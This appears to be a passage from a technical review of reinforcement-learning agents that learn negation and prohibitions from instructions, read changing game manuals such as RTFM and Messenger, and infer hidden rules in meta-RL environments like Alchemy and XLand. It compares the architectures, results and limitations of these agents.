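After training with six objects, the aligned network earned 1.8 times as much reward as a random agent on instructions about new objects, and the Atari network earned 2.87 times as much. These figures don't show which network followed the instructions better, because an agent can beat a random one without reading the instruction, by moving efficiently and touching everything on the map.

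León and colleagues therefore added a control. They placed two objects on a map, one that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. The agent received either a reliable instruction, which pointed to the rewarded object, or a deceptive one, which pointed to the other. An agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable ones and badly with deceptive ones, while an agent that ignores them should do equally well with both. They looked for at least twice as much reward with reliable instructions as with deceptive ones, a threshold they considered roughly comparable to Hill's result with 100 objects.

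The table gives the results for new objects in the Minecraft world, with the reward for reliable instructions first and for deceptive ones second. A random agent scores 1. The "or" maps contained four objects, and the instruction named two of them.

| Operator and number of training objects | Atari network | ResNet | Aligned network | Aligned network, untrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", 6 | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.52 / 3.49 | 2.20 / 0.44 | 2.23 / 1.04 |
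| "not", 20 | 3.94 / 3.97 | 3.09 / 1.26 | 4.40 / 0.14 | 2.25 / 0.94 |
| "or", 6 | 2.56 / 2.59 | 2.29 / 2.51 | 2.23 / 0.57 | 2.54 / 1.37 |
| "or", 20 | 2.63 / 2.68 | 2.16 / 2.23 | 3.53 / 0.44 | 2.82 / 1.07 |

The Atari network got its good scores without using the instructions. The aligned network followed both operators after training with six objects. For the results in the last column, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights throughout training, and the agent still passed the test on "not". This suggests that how the layers divide up the image matters more than what they learn.

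The results for "or" are less certain. For the aligned network with reliable instructions, the standard deviation over five runs was 4.79, more than the average reward. The paper gives the same deviation for 6 and 20 objects, and most of the other "or" deviations also repeat, which looks like a copying error.

In MiniGrid, the ResNet does not fit the tiles at all. After training with six objects, it ignored "not", scoring 3.02 with reliable instructions and 2.97 with deceptive ones. After training with twenty, it scored 5.05 with reliable instructions and 0.20 with deceptive ones. Training with more objects can therefore make up for a poorly fitting network, at least when instructions are given as text.

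### Why the two teams disagreed

León's ResNet followed "not" after training with 20 objects, but Hill's agent, with the same kind of image network, did only a little better than guessing after training with 40. León and colleagues traced the difference to when training stops. They had set aside six more objects as a validation set, tested each agent on them at intervals during training, and kept the weights that did best. This is uncommon in reinforcement learning, and Hill and colleagues had not done it.

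To test the effect of early stopping, León and colleagues trained the ResNet on 20 objects in the Minecraft world until it stopped improving on the training instructions. It then scored 1.18 with reliable "not" instructions and 1.61 with deceptive ones, so it tended to do the opposite of what the instruction required. With early stopping, it had scored 3.09 and 1.26. Scores on positive instructions changed little, from 3.30 and 1.10 with early stopping to 3.08 and 1.34 without it.

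They attribute this to networks overfitting different operators in different ways. An overtrained agent stops treating "not" as a separate symbol and treats "copper" and "not" together as a single word for every training object except copper, as Hill and colleagues had suspected. A positive instruction has no operator for the network to absorb into the noun, which may be why it survives overtraining.

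The explanation fits Hill's below-chance score well, but León and colleagues tested it in their own grid world and did not retrain an agent in Hill's room. Their method also uses more than six objects, because they need six others to choose the weights. In the Minecraft world, an agent can follow an instruction by comparing two pictures, whereas Hill's agent had to connect a word with a solid object seen from any angle. MiniGrid does use words, however, and the aligned network also passed the test on "not" there after training with six objects (2.01 and 0.41).

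### Prohibitions and latent goals

In both sets of experiments, "not a box" meant "get something other than a box". The negation in "avoid green until you reach blue" instead forbids something while the agent pursues another goal. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021) studied this second kind of negation in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, with tasks such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword".

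They also proposed a new network architecture. Suppose a robot in the middle of an empty room is told to "go to the red square", which is in the bottom right corner. If the square and the instruction both change to green, the robot should move the same way. A network could exploit this by determining what the instruction means in the current scene before choosing an action.

The "latent-goal" network therefore has two streams. The first processes the observation without access to the instruction, so it cannot learn which objects are good or bad. The second processes the observation and the instruction together, then compresses the result into just 16 numbers, called the latent goal. The layers that choose the action receive both streams, but because the latent goal is so small, they have to get most of their information about the surroundings from the first stream.

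León and colleagues trained agents on maps 7 to 10 squares wide and tested them on maps up to 22 squares wide, with objects or combinations kept out of the relevant training. They compared four designs for the middle of the network, each with and without latent goals. On the largest Minecraft maps, the best latent-goal network scored 65.3 and the best standard one 49.2, where 100 is the best single run. In MiniGrid the figures were 29.7 and 24.3. PrediNet, a design that compares pairs of features, gained the most from latent goals, rising from 38.0 to 65.3 on the largest Minecraft maps. But a network based on attention did slightly worse with latent goals on the two smaller sizes of Minecraft map.

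Both features of the design improved PrediNet's score on the largest maps. In this set of runs, the score fell from 61.8 to 41.2 when León and colleagues widened the bottleneck to 256 numbers, and to 44.4 when they instead let the first stream see the instruction.

They then repeated the deception test for prohibitions. The true task was always "avoid c until you reach p", with new objects. The agent received the full instruction, only the goal, or a deceptive instruction to move through c. A random agent scores 12.5.

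| Instruction given | Single layer | Single layer, latent goal | Attention | Attention, latent goal | PrediNet | PrediNet, latent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 44.6 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 43.8 | 17.5 | 43.6 |
| Goal only | 20.3 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Deceptive | 8.7 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

The standard PrediNet did no better with the prohibition than without it, so it had not learned to apply "avoid" to new objects, but the PrediNet with a latent goal had. The simplest design, a single ordinary layer with a latent goal, scored highest. León and colleagues expected an agent that understood the prohibition to score below random when deceived. The attention network with a latent goal did not quite meet that standard, though they count it as a success. The fourth design, a relation network, stayed close to random even with the full instruction.

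These agents needed far more practice than the "six examples" of 2020. They could draw on at least 200,000 different training tasks, and the Minecraft world had 20 training objects.

### Variety or architecture

The evidence supports both explanations. More objects helped Hill's agent and León's ResNet with no change to the network. When the training tasks were the same, the aligned network followed instructions that the Atari network ignored, and PrediNet learned the prohibition only with a latent goal. The PrediNet comparison also shows that aligned layers are not enough, because every network in it had image layers designed to fit the tiles.

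These changes may all work by making memorised lists less useful. More objects make the lists longer, and a bottleneck limits how much of them can reach the layers that choose the action. Early stopping would help for a related reason if the network learns the general operation before the lists. Neither team looked inside the networks to check this, and both say they cannot explain why generalisation appears when it does.

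Of the two remedies, variety requires more objects, but the designer doesn't need to know anything about them. Alignment requires the designer to know the size of the tiles, and a camera image of a real room has no tiles. In such cases, León and colleagues suggest searching automatically for a suitable network.

The results are mixed on the 2016 criticism. León's system uses explicit symbols to order the steps, but the network has to learn "not" and "or" from reward. It can apply them to new objects, which counts against the claim that this requires a built-in operator. But the networks that people would have picked by default often failed, sometimes while earning good rewards.

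### Negation in newer systems

A designer can also handle "not" and "or" outside the agent's network. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model translates each instruction into a logical expression, which an RL agent then carries out. For example, "Pick up a box that is not grey" becomes "not grey and box". The agent learned 162 tasks of this kind. However, errors can now come from the translation. A version with GPT-3.5 produced much noisier expressions than one with GPT-4 and performed worse, though both models are now old. Even GPT-3.5 produced some valid but oddly worded translations, such as "(ball and grey) or not ball" for the equivalent "a grey object or not a ball".

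Robotics researchers are also testing negation. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) includes negated instructions in its tests of vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on pretrained networks. It scores separately whether the robot reaches for the right object, grasps it and completes the task, so a failed grasp does not count as a misunderstanding. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) focuses on negated instructions.

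Language models learn something about "not" in pretraining, but small ones do not apply it reliably. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two models ten worked examples and then tested them on new sentences. One task was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". Qwen3-4B, the better of the two models, was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out the scope but only 33% when it had to give just its last word, although a model that understood scope well should manage both.

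Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for the operation inside the models. They recorded the internal activity that the worked examples produced, and inserted it into the model while it processed a new sentence without examples. If the model then performs the task, the inserted activity must carry much of the operation in a reusable form. This restored 80% to 90% of the answers that the models had got right with examples when the task was to find the negation word, and between none and half when it was to find the scope. The models have only 4 and 6 billion parameters and the tasks involve no reward, so the results are weak evidence of how well the largest current systems obey a prohibition. But researchers could use the method to test directly whether an RL agent stores "not" as a separate operation, which Hill and León could only infer from behaviour.

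## Rules written in a manual that changes every game

A game manual mostly describes how the game works, for example which weapons hurt which monsters. The agent has to work out what to do from that description, whereas an instruction such as "avoid green until you reach blue" tells it directly. Researchers have built games whose manual changes from one episode to the next, so an agent that relies on what it remembers from earlier games will usually lose. In the policy π(a | o, c), the context c is now a short piece of prose, and only some of it matters in any one episode.

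### From a goal to a sword

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game called Read to Fight Monsters. The agent moves around a small grid with two monsters and two items. It receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document that assigns monsters to teams and lists which items beat which types of monster. To win, it must pick up the right item and then attack the right monster.

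Suppose the grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to answer five questions, and the answers are in different places:

| Question | Where the answer is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team is the target? | Goal | Order of the Forest |
| Which monsters belong to it? | Document | Goblin, jaguar, lynx |
| Which of them is here, and what type is it? | Grid | Goblin, fire |
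| What beats fire monsters? | Document | Fanatical and shimmering items |
| Which of those items is here? | Grid | Fanatical sword |

The agent then walks to the sword and picks it up by entering its square. It attacks the goblin by entering the goblin's square. It can carry only one item, and each monster moves towards the agent 60% of the time. The agent loses if it fights the bat, or if it fights the goblin while carrying the hammer.

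The agent has to read the document more than once. The document names three monsters for the team, and only the grid shows that the goblin is the one present. The agent then has to reread the document knowing that this goblin is a fire monster.

In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and fanatical items may beat cold monsters. There are more than two million such set-ups, not counting differences in wording. No assignment of monster, team, item and type appears in both training and testing.

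### Searching the document again

txt2π, the network that Zhong and colleagues designed for this game, first condenses the goal into a vector. It then applies a form of attention. It compares the goal vector with a vector for each word of the document, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the word vectors. This sum summarizes the document, giving the most weight to the words most relevant to the goal.

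The network then passes the grid and the text through five layers. In each layer, the text and the grid adjust each other's features. The first adjustment turns the grid's features, X, into (1 + γ) × conv(X) + β, where conv is a convolution and the network computes γ and β from the text. The network then sets negative results to zero. Each layer also searches the document again, using a summary of the grid from the layer before, so a later layer can look up "fire" after an earlier one has picked out the goblin. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the search weights, the search based on the goal consistently found the clause about the target team. The later searches concentrated on words near monsters and item types, especially those on the grid.

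In the simplest version of the game, each team has one monster, each type has one weakness, and the monsters stand still. On new assignments, txt2π won 83% of games. An older design, in which the text adjusts the grid but not the reverse, won 49%, as did three versions of txt2π, each missing one component. These weaker versions often picked up an item at random and then attacked the right monster, so they used only part of the document. Their win rates were the same in training and testing, so the guessing could not be detected from the generalisation gap.

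txt2π won only 23% of its training games when it started on the full game, so Zhong and colleagues trained it in steps. They began with the simplest version, then let the monsters move, then put several monsters on each team and gave each type several weaknesses, and finally used more natural sentences in the document. The win rate in training fell from 85% with moving monsters to 77% with larger groups and 65% in the full game.

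On new assignments in the full game, agents won 55% of games on a 6 × 6 grid, and agents that trained and played on a 10 × 10 grid won 43%. Zhong and colleagues report that human players win consistently but give no figure. Results on the smaller grid varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. In good runs, which won about 80% of games, the agent fetched the right item and kept away from the wrong monster. In poor runs, it sometimes took the wrong item, apparently a failure of reading, and sometimes ran from monsters until time was up, apparently a failure of acting.

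### A manager that reads and a worker that walks

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used one network, the manager, for reading and another, the worker, for moving. The manager reads the goal and the document and picks an object to go to. The worker never receives the text. It gets the position of the chosen object and learns to reach it without touching anything else. The manager chooses the monster first and then the item that beats it, and the worker visits them in the opposite order.

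This pair won 84% of full games on the 6 × 6 grid and 96% on the 10 × 10 grid, without any training in steps. When the manager had to name the item first, the win rates dropped to 43% and 47%. Wang and colleagues point out that a manager that plans forwards has to work out all the later steps before it can name the first.

When given the correct targets, the worker won about 86% of games on the small grid and 96% on the large one, hardly more than with the trained manager. The manager's reading was therefore nearly perfect, and most of the remaining losses came from the worker's actions. Typically, the monsters trapped the player in a corner, which happens more easily on a small grid.

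However, this agent learned under easier conditions than txt2π. Wang and colleagues gave it a list of all the objects and their positions. They also trained the manager to imitate 100,000 successful sequences of targets collected from random walks, so it did not have to discover good plans while playing. They weakened the target monsters while training the worker, which changes the game, although they count not needing simplified versions of the game as an advantage of their method. The result shows that a network can learn to answer the five questions, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can learn to do so from reward as it plays.

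### When the manual and the grid share no words

Read to Fight Monsters makes it very easy to match the document to the game, because the goblin's square contains the same word the document uses, "goblin". Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this help in a game called Messenger. On its grid, a plane is an arbitrary symbol, such as the number 2, while the manual might call it an "airliner" or a "flying machine". The agent has to learn from experience which words go with which symbols, a step researchers call grounding.

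The agent must collect a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. Any of the twelve kinds of character can hold the message, be the goal or be the enemy. Two games can look identical and still require opposite actions, because only the manual gives the roles. Hanjie and colleagues paid people to write more than 5,000 descriptions, which contain synonyms and typing errors. To make the test harder for an agent that memorises, they gave each character in the test games a role it never had in training.

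An agent could in principle learn what "mage" refers to by noting which symbol is always present when the word is in the manual. Hanjie and colleagues prevented this for half of the characters. In training, the mage, the orb and the sword always appear together, so each of the three words occurs equally often with each of the three symbols. The agent has to act to tell them apart. If it touches one of the symbols and receives the message, and the mage has the message according to the manual, then that symbol must be the mage.

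Their agent, EMMA, uses attention to pick out the sentence about each object. Every symbol has a learned vector q, and the network computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for every sentence i in the manual. The weight of sentence i for that symbol comes from the product q · kᵢ, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. EMMA then replaces the symbol on the grid with the weighted sum of the values. The layers that choose the action therefore receive something like "enemy, chasing" at a certain position, but no direct information that the enemy is a mage. This makes it hard for them to memorise what mages did in earlier games, much as León and colleagues' latent goals limited the information that could reach the layers that choose actions.

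Messenger has three stages. In the first, three motionless objects stand two steps away, and the agent has to touch the right one. In the second, the objects can chase the agent or flee from it, and it has to fetch and deliver the message. The third stage adds two enemies that look exactly like the message carrier and the goal. For example, there may be two thieves, and the manual describes the approaching one as the message carrier and the fleeing one as an enemy. The agent has to watch how they move to tell which is which. The manual also describes a character who is not in the game.

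The table gives percentage win rates on test games. The "word counts" agent matches sentences to symbols only by how often they occur together. The fourth agent is a version of EMMA that receives the correct sentence for each object.

| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Word counts | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| EMMA with correct matches | 97 | 87 | 80 |
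| Humans | 98 | 98 | 84 |

In training, txt2π won 98% of games in stage 1 and 94% in stage 2, but on the test games of those stages it did worse than random play, which won 7.8% and 2.1% of training games. It had evidently memorised the characters' training roles, which no longer apply in the test games. The same network had generalised well in Read to Fight Monsters. Messenger removes the shared words, but it also has only 44 training games, whereas the earlier game had millions of set-ups. Either change could have made txt2π more likely to memorise, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

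EMMA matched words to symbols even where word counts did not help. On stage 2 training games whose characters always appear together, it won 95%, compared with 22% for the word-counting agent. It also won 75% of stage 2 test games when the manual used synonyms it had not seen before. It was less good at working out roles by elimination. When Hanjie and colleagues deleted one of the three sentences, its win rate fell to 33%, although the other two usually reveal the missing role. When they trained it with some negated descriptions, such as "the mage is not the message", it won 59% of stage 2 test games on average. The standard deviation over three runs was 33 points, so at least one run must have scored far below that average.

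In stage 3, EMMA won only 22% of its training games, so it had not learned the task. The version that was given the correct match between sentences and objects won 80% of test games, which shows that the network could play the stage well enough with that information. EMMA could not learn from reward how to connect "fleeing" or "heading closer" with positions that change from one step to the next, even though it received the last three observations at once.

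EMMA's success in the earlier stages also depended on a design that suits Messenger. In *SILG*, Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) trained one network design separately on Read to Fight Monsters, Messenger and three other games. With a memory added, it won 99% of games in the simplest version of Read to Fight Monsters. On the first stage of Messenger, the basic design won no games. Adding EMMA's attention, a pretrained language model and two other features raised this to 31%, still far below EMMA's 85%. EMMA's attention made the agent learn less well on most of the other games. It represents each object using only the text, which is a handicap when the text leaves something out.

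### Learning movement by prediction

Wang and colleagues' manager and worker also won 93% of test games in stage 2 of Messenger, but only 13% in stage 3. The manager chooses its targets before anything has moved, so it has to guess which of two identical characters carries the message and which of two others is the goal, and it has a one in four chance of getting both right. The manual alone does not contain enough information to finish the task, so Wang and colleagues argue that stage 3 is not a suitable test of reading. But people win 84% of these games by reading the manual and watching what happens.

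Reward gives an agent little to learn from here, because it arrives at most twice in a game and does not indicate which word or movement mattered. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent learn language by using it to predict what will happen next. If the manual describes a fleeing wizard, an agent that has connected the words with the right object can predict that object's position better at every step, whether or not it earns a reward.

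The Dynalang agent receives one image and one piece of text, roughly a word, at each time step. Its world model, a network that simulates the environment, compresses them into an internal representation and uses this and the agent's action to predict the next representation. The world model also learns to reconstruct the image, the text and the reward, and to predict whether the game continues. A separate policy learns to choose actions by training on sequences that the world model generates.

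Dynalang learned faster than EMMA and was the only agent in the comparison to make real progress on stage 3. But Lin and colleagues measured this on training games, with only two runs. Given txt2π's near-perfect training scores, that is not enough to show that Dynalang can read a new manual. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) is a more recent attempt at the same problem, using Messenger and a variant called MESSENGER-WM. Its agent must learn from rewards and observed changes which roles, names and movements belong to which symbols.

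Lin and colleagues also found that more text can make a reward-trained agent worse. In a simulated household, they added hints about where objects were, how to open the bins and when to turn around. The hints improved Dynalang's scores but lowered those of R2D2, an established agent that learns its policy directly from reward. R2D2 did learn to use the task descriptions and the corrections telling it to turn around, which were the kinds of text most closely tied to reward.

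### What pretraining on text makes easier

Pretraining helps the agent learn the manual's wording. Dynalang struggled when it started on stage 2 of Messenger and had to learn every word from scratch. Using word representations from T5, a pretrained language model, helped a lot. Pretraining Dynalang only on Messenger manuals closed much of the gap between learning from scratch and using T5's representations, and pretraining it on two million short stories eventually worked even better than T5. The stories contained no images, actions or rewards, so the agent could learn only about language from them.

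An agent cannot, however, learn from text alone that the number 2 stands for a plane. EMMA used a pretrained language model, BERT, to process its manuals, but still had to learn by playing which words matched which symbols. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues found that BERT helped their design to generalise in Messenger but did not improve its results on the other games. One possible reason is that a general language model has learned little of the specialised vocabulary of a fantasy game.

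Language models can also play Messenger without any training on the game. In *SmartPlay*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-4, which reached 87% and 90% of the human score on the first stage and 93% and 97% on the second. A first-stage game earns either 1 or −1, so these scores correspond to winning roughly nine games in ten, about as many as EMMA.

But the language models had an easier task than EMMA. A program described the grid to them in English, with lines such as "airplane 7 steps to your south", where EMMA received only a symbol. These descriptions supplied the link between words and objects, and GPT-4 could already read the manual because of its pretraining. The models still had to deal with synonyms and loose descriptions, as in one example where the manual makes a whale the goal and the best match on the grid is a fish. The prompt also advised them to list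 the objects, match each one with a description and decide whether touching it was good or bad, which is most of the reasoning the game requires. Wu and colleagues reported no scores for the third stage, where names alone are not enough.

GPT-4 could also win these short games, but it did worse in longer ones. In Crafter, a survival game with many interlocking goals, it reached only 26% to 32% of the human score. In Minecraft, Wu and colleagues often saw language models walk several steps north and then south again, undoing their own exploration. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

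The program that describes the grid works as a labelling function, with the same risk of error. In the example with the whale, the plane is the enemy and a robot carries the message. If the program labelled the plane a robot, even a model that interpreted the manual correctly would move into the enemy.

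## Hidden rules and agents trained from scratch

Without a manual or an instruction, an agent can learn a rule only by trying things and observing what happens. Meta-RL trains agents to do this. Each episode consists of several trials under one hidden rule. The environment resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. Its weights stay fixed during an episode, so it must store anything it learns about the current rule in that memory. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for methods that adapt entirely in this way.

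The memory can be the internal state of a recurrent network, or a record of earlier steps that a transformer can search using attention. The network usually receives its previous action and reward with each new observation, so it can connect what it did with what followed. Training maximises the return over the whole episode, so an experiment that earns nothing in the first trial can become more likely if it leads to more reward in later trials.

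### Four rules and two trials

Suppose a robot is on a floor with four zones, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. A hidden rule requires it to visit one particular zone, and the four possible rules are equally likely. In each trial, the robot has time to visit two zones, and it learns only at the end whether it has earned the reward of 1.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to use the result of a trial. The new probability of each rule is proportional to its old probability times the probability that this rule would have produced the observed result:

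P(rule | result) ∝ P(rule) × P(result | rule)

In the first trial, the robot visits red and blue and earns nothing. This result is impossible if the rule is red or blue, and certain if it is green or yellow. In the second trial, the robot visits only green and earns 1, so the rule must be green.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After visiting red and blue, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
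| After visiting green, reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each trial halves the number of possible rules, which is the most a yes-or-no result can achieve on average. If the reward signal were wrong 10% of the time, green would have a probability of 88% after the same two trials, and another check might be useful.

The robot also has to decide whether an experiment is worth the reward it gives up. In the second trial, it could visit both green and yellow, which would guarantee the reward but teach it nothing. Suppose the reward is 1 and each visit subtracts 0.2. Visiting both zones earns 0.6 in every trial. Visiting only green earns 0.3 on average in the second trial, but the robot then knows the rule and earns 0.8 in each later one. The experiment increases the expected total if at least two more trials follow.

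In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) describe meta-RL as inference at two speeds. Over many training episodes, the network's weights slowly come to reflect what all the rules have in common, such as the fact that exactly one colour earns the reward. Within an episode, the network's memory quickly comes to reflect which rule applies. In theory, with enough training, the network can behave like an agent that calculates probabilities explicitly, even if it never does so itself. Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built a game to test whether strong agents behave this way in practice.

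### The chemistry of Alchemy

In Alchemy, the agent stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its value (−3, −1, 1 or 15 points). Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent scores a stone's value by dropping the stone into the cauldron before the trial ends. An episode has ten 60-second trials.

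The hidden rule, or "chemistry", can be pictured as a cube. Every stone is at one of the eight corners, and a potion moves it along an edge to a neighbouring corner. Each corner has three coordinates, each either −1 or 1. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that the best corner is worth 15 instead of 3. A stone at the worst corner therefore needs at least three potions, one for each coordinate, to reach the best.

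In three quarters of episodes, some edges are missing, so a potion may work only on stones with a certain value of another coordinate. A stone one step from the best corner can need three potions if the edge between them is missing. The first makes the stone worse, the second changes the coordinate that was wrong, and the third reverses the first change. An agent will never find this route if it uses only potions that immediately raise a stone's value.

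| How long it lasts | What it covers |
|---|---|
| One trial | Which stones and potions are on the table, where they are, and the lighting |
| One episode | What each potion colour does, which appearance belongs to which corner, and which edges are missing |
| Every episode | The cube, the values of its corners, the pairing of the potions, and the limits on which edges can be missing |

The permanent facts make fast learning possible. Potions come in opposite pairs (red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise), so an agent that sees red make a stone larger can infer that green makes stones smaller. Each colour moves all stones in the same direction. Except where edges are missing, a player who knows these facts needs to see the effects of only three potions, one from each pair.

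The number of possible chemistries is 167,424. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) gives this as the product of 109 arrangements of edges, 48 ways of assigning effects to potion colours and 32 ways of assigning appearances to corners.

### Agents that ignored their own evidence

Wang and colleagues trained two established agents, IMPALA with a recurrent memory and V-MPO with a transformer. Both scored above zero in the 3D game only after training on a single fixed chemistry, with extra rewards for using potions.

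Wang and colleagues wrote three programs for comparison. The "random heuristic" picks a stone and dips it in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points or the potions run out. The ideal observer is given the rules that generate chemistries, tracks which chemistries are still possible, and searches for the actions with the highest expected score in the current trial. The oracle also searches, but it is given the current chemistry from the start.

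| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

The oracle scores only about 4 points more than the ideal observer, so a good player loses almost no points by having to discover the chemistry. V-MPO's score was about 8% of the way from the random heuristic's to the ideal observer's, and IMPALA scored lower than the heuristic.

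The symbolic version removes vision and movement. The agent receives a list of the features of every stone and potion, and acts by naming a stone and the potion or cauldron to put it in. V-MPO did no better there than in the 3D game, even though it trained for a billion episodes, an average of about 6,000 for each possible chemistry.

By the end of the episode, V-MPO's actions had produced enough evidence to rule out most chemistries, and an ideal observer watching them would have known nearly everything about the current one. But V-MPO used as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer. Wang and colleagues also compared V-MPO's choices with those of two simple models of a player, one that took the opposite pairs into account and one that did not. V-MPO's choices matched the second model better.

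The researchers then gave the agent extra information to find out what it lacked. When V-MPO received the true chemistry in the symbolic game, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. It also improved greatly when it instead received only the list of chemistries that the evidence had not yet ruled out. The agent could therefore act on a rule but had not learned to infer one. In the 3D game, the same inputs helped less unless the agent also received the symbolic description of the table, which suggests it had trouble connecting the information with what it saw.

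The most surprising improvement came from an extra training task, in which the network had to predict how many stones of each appearance and how many potions of each colour were present. In the symbolic game, this task alone raised the score close to the ideal observer's, with no extra information during testing. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because that is about as hard as playing well. V-MPO's network could evidently learn to infer the chemistry, but training on reward alone had not led it to do so.

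### Naming the potion by its colour

A much smaller agent came close to the ideal observer's score within the year. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) combined a recurrent network with a small transformer that searched a memory of past potion uses. The agent, trained on a single graphics card, scored 272.9 in symbolic Alchemy.

Most of the gain came from changing how the agent specifies its actions. In the original version, an action refers to a potion by its position in a list, for example "put stone 1 in potion 2". Potion 2 may be pink in one trial and orange in the next, so the same action has different effects even though the chemistry is the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues let the agent choose a colour instead, and software picked a potion of that colour. They also replaced the list of twelve potions in the agent's input with a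 count for each colour. The agent scored 243.8 with the new actions and the original inputs, compared with 156.3 when both were original, which is about the same as V-MPO.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept the agent from storing anything in its searchable memory, the best version's score fell from 272.9 to 168.9. The version with the original inputs and actions scored the same with and without stored memories, so it had not learned to use them. By changing the inputs and actions, the designers had solved part of the problem before training began, as GenZ-LTL's designers had with sensors that hid the difference between colours. In principle, a network could learn to look up the colour of potion 2 before choosing it, but neither this agent nor the basic V-MPO did.

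Small penalties for wasted actions during training also helped the agent. Without them it scored 236.1, which AlKhamissi and colleagues take as a sign that it explored too little on its own.

The researchers tested the agent's grasp of the permanent facts by counting mistakes that a player who understood each fact would never make. For example, if red has turned a round stone pointed, there is no reason to use red on a stone that is already pointed. If orange makes stones larger, there is no reason to try yellow on a small one. The agent made many of these mistakes, though far fewer than the random heuristic, and the ideal observer made none. In episodes with no missing edges, the agent scored 309.9, close to the ideal observer's 313.3, so most of the remaining gap came from missing edges.

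In *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) kept the original actions and separated inference from the choice of actions. They recorded a million episodes of random play and trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from the episode so far. To predict what a potion will do in the eighth trial, the transformer has to infer the chemistry from the first seven. A search program then used these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and pick the most promising one.

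The score depended heavily on how much the program searched. With 100 search steps per move, it scored 79.3, far below the random heuristic. With 500 it scored 161.8, and with 10,000 it scored 251.5. V-MPO, which doesn't need to search when it plays, had reached 155.4 after a thousand times as many training episodes. When Pinon and colleagues replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, the part of the prediction error that comes from not knowing the chemistry rose from 0.066 to 0.11.

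As with Dynalang, prediction gives the network something to learn from at every step, which may be why it helped both V-MPO and Pinon's system. Choosing good experiments is a separate problem, and researchers still use Alchemy to study it. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), the agent may combine any stone with any potion at each step and must find out how they react. The results there and in two other settings suggest that rewarding an agent simply for surprising outcomes works poorly when observations are noisy.

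### More tasks and a larger network

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team kept reward as the main source of learning and greatly increased the variety of tasks, the size of the network and the amount of training. Their agent, AdA, plays in XLand, a simulated 3D world that they estimate can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

Each XLand task has a set of production rules, which may be visible, partly hidden or completely hidden from the agent. For example, a rule might say that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The goal might require the purple cube, while another rule destroys the sphere and makes the goal impossible for the rest of the trial. The agent always receives the goal in coded form. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and training episodes have between one and six trials.

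Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn much from, so the team selected tasks automatically. They compared AdA's results on each new task with a do-nothing player's results, and discarded tasks that seemed to offer nothing to learn. They also kept an archive of tasks on which AdA, by their estimate, fell furthest short of what it could achieve in its last trial, and trained it on those repeatedly. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained on its own. The largest version had more than 500 million parameters.

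AdA was then tested on hand-written tasks it had never trained on. It typically tried combinations of objects in its first trials, found a solution, and improved that solution in later trials. This took minutes at most, about as long as trained human players needed. Agents with an ordinary recurrent memory failed to adapt in this world, while agents with either of two kinds of attention-based memory did much better. Results also improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

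It is hard to say what explains the difference between AdA's results and V-MPO's results in Alchemy. A transformer memory alone is not enough, since V-MPO had one too. But nobody has run the two agents on the same game, and AdA's tasks often revealed some of the rules. The comparison with people shows that AdA adapts quickly, but not how much of the available evidence it uses. Wang and colleagues could measure this in Alchemy by comparing V-MPO with an ideal observer, but XLand does not have one. XLand's held-out tasks also use the same language of goals and production rules as the training tasks, so they test new combinations of familiar kinds of rule.

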